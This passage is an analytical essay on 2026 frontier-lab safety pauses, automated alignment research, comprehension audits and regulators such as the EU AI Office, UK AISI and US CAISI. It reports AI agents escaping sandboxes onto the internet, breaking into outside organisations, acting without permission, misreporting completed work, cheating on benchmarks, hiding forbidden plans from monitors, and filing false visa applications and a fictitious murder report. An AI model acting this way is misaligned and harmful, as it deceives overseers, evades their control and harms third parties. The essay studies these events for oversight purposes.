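| Summer | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training environments | Probably its own models' break-ins | Several weeks for the training environments |
| 7 August | OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | It could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level | Much of the work was still on hold on 18 August |
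| 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra | It judged the safeguards sufficient | Access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions stayed limited |
| 20 September | OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training got onto the internet | 11 days, until 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in its own safety tests | OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

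The July break-in affected Hugging Face and four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the pause to isolate its models better and monitor more of their activity. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous and missed some runs in which models used tools.

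OpenAI said the costs and delays to its research were great. The monitoring alone needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Sam Altman presented the slowdown as one the company had always promised if capabilities outstripped "the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not promise to wait. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But on 30 July it had disclosed that Claude models breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the work the company stopped.

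### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the clearest case of a lab acting on an if-then commitment. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and it announced the pause the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not wait for proof that Astra had those capabilities, and it did not need anyone outside the company to discover the danger first.

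OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. In an expert-led test, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task.

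Only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release. That may have been enough time, since OpenAI had been strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards with each model since February. Or, under pressure from rivals, the company may have persuaded itself that it was enough. Outsiders cannot easily tell which happened, because OpenAI wrote the rule, ran most of the tests and decided whether the results satisfied it.

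### How the September pause ended

On 20 September a research model that should have had no internet access got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under rules OpenAI published in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. If this alert had that priority, staff took much longer than the rules allowed.

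OpenAI ended its pause and resumed training on 1 October, which it disclosed on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, including reaching the live internet and passing messages between systems that should have been separate. OpenAI then repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

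OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This claim is limited because it doesn't rule out a route that is difficult to use. Still, the exercise found real weaknesses, and the company did more than wait for the news coverage to fade.

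### What the shelved model shows

GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but it sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or gave a false account of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The persistence that makes a model useful for long tasks can also lead it to ignore the limits set on its work.

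The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest of all the stops to refuting the third premise, because OpenAI gave up a planned product launch. But OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at most 47 days after GPT-6.1 Astra was due, so its customers did not wait long. A model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have held it back even if safety had been only a small part of its reasons.

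Every pause of known length was short. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a lab that loses two weeks falls about 8% behind and can probably catch up. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described a competitive disadvantage from pausing the training and testing of its most capable models, and argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind. The pauses show that competition doesn't always prevent a lab from slowing down, but they are much weaker evidence that a lab would stop for six months if its safety research needed that long.

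### Stopping before harm, and who could insist on it

OpenAI did better at stopping before harm when deciding what to release. It restricted Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. Its stops during training and testing mostly came after something had gone wrong. The July pause followed a break-in at another company, and by the time of the September stop the model was already on the internet. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

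OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives one reason for the difference. The company discovered the new failures in its long-running model only when staff used it, because its existing tests had not caught them. An if-then commitment cannot prevent such failures if no test detects that its condition has been met. Labs have an obvious point at release to stop and review the evidence, but a training run can become dangerous at any time.

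Outsiders had little formal part in these decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. The reviewers may consult the company's Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee their decisions. The board can in principle overrule managers who want to resume, but it remains part of the organisation that loses by waiting.

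METR and Redwood Research had more access than most outsiders. On 22 October they reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. One flaw could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards on its released products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Training had resumed three weeks before they published.

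California's frontier AI law gives labs some reason to keep their promises, because a company that violates its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation, however. In the two-lab example, a fine deters a lab only if it is larger than what the lab gains by continuing. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, $1 million paid for about half an hour of computing power. A company could also avoid the fine by writing a vaguer framework, unless someone else set its minimum contents.

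OpenAI has asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A lab in a race has a selfish reason to want this, since a rule that slowed both labs in the example would raise each one's result from 25 to 45. A leading lab might also like a rule that its smaller rivals would struggle to afford. The request is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a regulator that could keep a pause going after the company wanted to end it.

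## Whether AI systems can do the safety research

Labs would have less need to slow down if safety research sped up along with AI capabilities. Some people expect AI to make this happen. They argue that capable models can do research, including safety research, so each gain in capability should speed up safety work too, and the gap between them need not widen. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that models already contribute to the development of their successors, and asks whether they can help alignment researchers as much.

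If AI sped up safety research only as much as capability research, safety research would not keep pace. Suppose a lab builds a new generation of models every eight months, and making each one safe takes twelve months of research (both numbers are invented). If AI makes both kinds of work ten times faster, a new generation arrives every 24 days and needs 36 days of safety research. The lab still finishes only two thirds of the safety research in time, and regulators have weeks to react instead of months. To close the gap, AI must speed up safety research more than capability research, or labs must give safety a larger share of the automated effort. At Anthropic, safety got about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research in July's sample week.

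People must also be able to check the results, and the models must do the work faithfully. A faked safety result can lead people to stop looking for a danger that is still there, whereas a faked capability result usually comes to light when the new model turns out to be no better.

### Failures that researchers can already measure

The best evidence that AI systems can do safety research comes from an experiment published in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, openly available models.

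| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
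| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of the goal instead of the goal itself |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Four agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five more then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read each other's results and extend each other's code, but they were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers or train on the test questions.

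Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% closes half of its gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. A method that fails to improve any one of the benchmarks scores zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

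The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing mostly held up in longer simulated conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These checks matter because an agent that tries many methods may find one that scores well on the test without fixing the failure.

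Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven, the agents' best method outperformed the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic.

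Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents saw their scores and kept trying. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly due to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but a researcher who had seen that result might have been able to fix the problem. The comparison does show that agents can search through methods far more cheaply than people can, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

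More surprisingly, the agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs that began from a researcher's idea. At least for these failures, they did not need an expert to tell them where to start.

In a smaller study that came closer to what a lab would want, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on this data raised the model's score on a simulated audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The comparison probably overstates how well Sonnet 5 did, because it was working to improve the score on that audit. Still, the hopeful argument depends on weaker models being able to make stronger ones behave better, and Sonnet 5 did so here.

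A second monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. But Opus 4.8 also confirmed which flagged attempts were cheating, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might escape detection more often.

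The agents need a benchmark to improve on. OpenAI discovered some failures only when its staff used a model for very long tasks, and the agents could not have worked on those failures because no test for them existed. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work, since each attempt would take days instead of half an hour. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

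### Research questions without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One, by researchers at AISI and elsewhere, was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. One of each original paper's authors then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

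Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. Their literature surveys impressed the reviewers, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

The agents went wrong when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests. It then argued that no detector of the kind could work, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". The other agent had planned about 40 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both stopped with more than half of their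 model budget unspent.

Repeating the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the first set of software was probably not to blame. However, two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work. The paper acknowledges that Kapoor and Narayanan, who led the project with several colleagues, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

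Because both studies used Opus 4.8, the difference in results probably comes mostly from the tasks. An agent with a score can try something, see whether the score rises and try again, but an agent given an open question has to judge whether its evidence is good enough, and the agents given open questions judged badly. Much of the most important safety research involves open questions, such as whether a model passed its tests because it is safe or only because it recognised that it was being tested.

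Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. In these two cases, poor judgment was a bigger obstacle than dishonesty.

### Automation also speeds up capability research

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In over 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts of the task under close direction. Anthropic found no area where Claude worked fully autonomously.

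The index is a rough guide, since Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records and had its own models rate the work. According to Business Today, the company acknowledges that using AI to judge AI's work is risky and that labs have no standard method for such measurements. Still, the rise in the index is probably too large to be an artefact of the ratings.

Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions that OpenAI published an update on automating research earlier in September. OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed most tasks of four to eight hours, so the system needs a lot of help.

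If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each generation may arrive sooner than the last. Hinton, Bengio, scientists from the labs and others published a paper in September on the extreme case, an intelligence explosion. If one generation takes eight months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all future generations would arrive within 16 months. If each takes 90% as long, they would take 80 months. In practice, shortages of chips or good ideas would end either series early, but in the faster case safety researchers would have only about two weeks between the fourth generation and the fifth.

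No lab has reported a sustained doubling in the speed of its research. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By then Claude was writing a large majority of the company's code. Amdahl's law explains how both can be true. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before. The slowest remaining step limits progress, and at Anthropic that step is human code review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

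Anthropic's estimates of its own speed deserve some caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated. METR later estimated that the pace of Anthropic's capability gains had roughly doubled, but this estimate was very uncertain.

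### Ten times the output, the same reviewers

Suppose that a safety team produces 10 results a week, and that one in 20 contains a serious error. Its reviewers have 40 hours, so they spend four hours on each result and catch 80% of the errors. On average, one error gets past them every ten weeks. (These numbers are invented too.)

Agents then raise the team's output to 100 results a week, with the same error rate and the same reviewers. If the reviewers still spend four hours on each result, they can check only 10 of the 100. The team now makes five errors a week, and 4.6 of them get through, 46 times as many as before. The reviewers could instead spend 24 minutes on each result. If that catches only 20% of the errors, four a week get through. The team could also use only properly checked results, but it would then have 10 a week, as it did before the agents.

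AI could do the reviewing, as it already does when Anthropic monitors its agents. About 30,000 of these agents work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, or one or two in every thousand, and people see about 50 of those. People therefore look at fewer than one record in a million. This can work if the monitors are good at choosing the 50, but people cannot learn how often the monitors miss something by looking only at flagged records.

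AI reviewers may also share the blind spots of the agents they check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that automated research could lead a lab to trust a dangerous model even if no AI tries to sabotage the work. The paper focuses mainly on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge wrongly, such as deciding what a set of tests implies about a model's behaviour in the real world.

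One of their reasons is that similar agents make similar mistakes. A lab might have ten studies suggesting that a model is safe, each with a 10% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same assumption and mislead only when it is wrong, the chance is 10%. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to produce studies closer to the second case. A reviewer who treats those studies as independent will be far too confident, even if each study's uncertainty estimate is accurate.

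Training may also make mistakes harder to see. If people reward agents for research that looks right, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people do not notice. Models already misreport their work under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished.

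Human researchers also make errors and share assumptions, and later work has usually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this would happen quickly enough in alignment, because a lab might act on a mistaken safety assessment before anyone finds the mistake. Capability researchers can check their results more easily, by testing whether a new model does better. So AI may speed up capability research more than safety research even if it is equally good at both, because people can use the capability results sooner.

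Chen and colleagues' experiment avoids much of the problem by using benchmarks to check the work. The fourth premise becomes weaker as more safety research can be checked this way. Somebody still has to decide whether the benchmarks measure the right thing, and Kirgis and colleagues' results are a reason not to leave that decision to the agents yet.

### Comprehension audits

A lab could also limit its use of automated research to what its staff understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes a way to enforce this. It quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that people were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models.

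In a comprehension audit, an auditor chooses a piece of work, such as a change to how the lab trains its models, and studies it. The auditor then calls in the people responsible at short notice, so they have little time to cram. The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For every important part, at least one of them must be able to explain the design, what the code does and why they made their choices. They must also show that they examined the results carefully. They do not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because the field does not understand that well enough.

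If they fail, the lab would have to pause every release that depends on the work, including internal ones, until they have filled the gap. After repeated failures, the unit responsible would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw what it had released. The proposal forbids punishing individuals because punishment would give them more reason to hide what they do not know.

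Auditors would not need to examine everything. If a proportion p of a lab's work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Auditors can't judge from a single failure how widespread the problem is. Seventeen audits have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure even if only 5% of the work would fail, so auditors would need more audits to tell an isolated lapse from a general loss of understanding.

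Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of such a loss in open-source AI projects, where code and reviews are public. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, a typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on the larger amount of code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. So reviewers may be working about as hard as before on nearly three times as much code, as in the example of the safety team.

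Comments are only a rough measure of understanding, because people can read code carefully without commenting on it. Labs also work differently from open-source projects. But randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence that relying on AI can reduce understanding. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and, on average, did not work significantly faster.

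Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a frontier lab, and the grading standards are untested. Auditors would need expertise close to that of the staff they question, and few independent organisations have it. Most of those depend on labs for voluntary access, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Labs would also be tempted to weaken the audits, since a lab that passed them honestly could move only as fast as its staff could understand its research. Bodkin and colleagues think a legal requirement on competing labs would be the best protection against this.

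The audits would also miss errors that well-informed people make. A team could pass an audit by explaining exactly how its test for deception works, even if the test fails to detect deception by a model that recognizes it is being tested.

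## What public bodies can and cannot do now

Bodkin and colleagues thought comprehension audits would work best as a legal requirement, which somebody outside the labs would have to enforce. The fifth premise is that no existing outside body can correct the imbalance between safety research and capabilities. To correct it, a body would need the powers to inspect a lab's work, set requirements for it, stop an activity and punish breaches. The European Union has come closest to giving one office all four.

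### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which power products such as chatbots and agents. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies with the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model.

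The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. By comparison, US law let the FAA propose a fine of at most about $3.1 million against Boeing after flight 1282. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) mentions a higher maximum of 7% or €35 million, which applies to practices the Act bans outright, such as generating sexual images of people without their consent.

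Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects the authorities to issue more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he argues that ordering a company to stop using a system until it can prove compliance could hurt it more than a single penalty.

The Office starts by asking a company for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, and it can then order changes, restrict the model or impose a fine. It sent its first requests in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that safety questions went to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some from China (reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska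 chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The questions covered security, independent outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Another set, about copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published the required summaries.

Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office called each letter a "Simple request for information". That label makes it less clear how far companies were obliged to answer. A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system but risks a fine if its reply is misleading. For general-purpose models, Mondaq describes a formal power to demand documents, with a warning of fines for incorrect or incomplete answers.

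*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. These are the right questions, but they came about four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whereas the FAA grounded Boeing's aircraft the day after the blowout. In those four months OpenAI had paused some training, restarted it, paused again after another incident and resumed.

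The Office has held these powers for only a few months, so its record is weak evidence of how it will act. Virkkunen considers the Act adequate to the new risks. In August she said Europe had anticipated them and called the Act "a clear, risk-based and durable framework", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Act's text supports her view for released models.

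It is less certain that the Office can judge a lab's evidence. Virkkunen said that advanced models are getting harder to evaluate, and that evaluating them takes great expertise and enough time. A panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, support the Office and the national authorities. But in an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results, and urge the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, with fines and removal from the market.

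Insiders could help the Office decide what to investigate. Staff and contractors of companies that provide general-purpose models can report problems and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. California protects only reports to certain officials and colleagues, so the inbox gives lab employees another way to inform a regulator. The public has less access because the Office's complaints form does not cover the duties on general-purpose models.

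The Office's authority is less certain over a model that a lab uses only internally. Stan describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, but the Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and its preamble excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market. The preamble also provides that the duties should always apply to the riskiest models. If an unreleased model writes a lab's software, the lab could argue that the model is still a research tool, and the Office could argue that it is too dangerous to exempt.

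Even if the Office won that argument, its strongest sanction would be to remove a model from the European market. An American lab would lose customers, but it could keep training and using the model in the United States.

### Britain's testers and the price of needing permission

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a strong record of testing but no legal power over labs. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating the leading models. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra were among the most informative published on that model.

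AISI also has influence inside the British government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives these links as part of the reason AISI seems to matter more than its American counterpart, CAISI, although neither can regulate a lab. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Claude Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

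AISI lost some of its access to unreleased models in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, which had not happened with an earlier Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September.

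METR, a small American nonprofit, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but the British government reportedly could not examine the model.

In October, the US government reversed its position and allowed American developers to give Britain early access again, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the change on 12 October. When a reporter asked how long it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

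AISI may have missed early access to as many as four models in about six weeks. It had no legal right to test them, so it could not appeal. A British law requiring testing before release would give it that right and force labs to comply or stay out of the British market. But the US government could still forbid an American company from handing over an unreleased model.

### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In September, the White House wanted to put the centre's American access first.

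By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the centre versions with reduced safeguards or none, which let testers measure what a model can do instead of only how often it refuses. The centre's agreements also allow it to test in classified settings, where officials can use secret information about weapons or cyberattacks.

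But the centre depends on agreements with the labs, and neither the labs nor the federal government is legally required to act on its findings. Under a June 2026 executive order, access to models before release remains voluntary. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie says federal policy relies mostly on voluntary safeguards, including a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations.

The centre is also small and unstable. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and AISI's at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million a year. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

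Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that it was hard for the centre to recruit experts who could earn much more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The centre does employ some very skilled people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on language models at OpenAI.

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. In June the administration stopped the centre publishing its model assessments. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff now also report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the findings to please the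 industry, while others think a closer link to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Outsiders will struggle to tell who is right while the assessments remain unpublished.

The US government has nevertheless shown that it can block a frontier model. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the models went offline for a time. The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

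The centre belongs to the same department and seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, so in principle one department could both find a danger and act on it. But Transformer reports that the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and that the centre's evaluations had little influence. A decision made this way could block a safe model or let a dangerous one through. It also gives a lab little guidance on which safeguards would satisfy the government.

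Export controls are also unsuited to much of the problem. They restrict who may receive a model, but the September incident at OpenAI happened during training, when the company had not offered the model to anyone.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it has 120 days to recommend what part the federal government should play in overseeing AI, so its report is due by 1 February 2027.

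Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and has no background in technology (AFP, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). His experience may still be useful, because much of what he has to design is a system for companies to report problems and the government to respond. At its first meeting, the Force set up committees on reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and Trump's council of science advisers is to study the risks (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*).

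The Force made its first demand within a week. Anthropic had disclosed that, during tests, its models submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website and reported a fictitious murder to the Philadelphia police. On 9 October the Force declared that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and called this a national security duty. It specified no penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it was unclear how anyone would check compliance.

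Eight days later Clayton said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes the Force as still considering mandatory reporting, so the 9 October statement was a demand from senior officials, not yet a rule. Labs still have good reason to comply, because the same administration has already taken one company's models offline.

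The Force's second job is to keep the United States ahead in AI. Clayton argues that falling behind would itself increase the risks, particularly from the country's adversaries. That may be true, but this job gives the Force a reason to hesitate before it recommends stopping an American lab, especially if the danger is uncertain and a Chinese competitor is close.

### The White House Accord

Five days before he announced the Force, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

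1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

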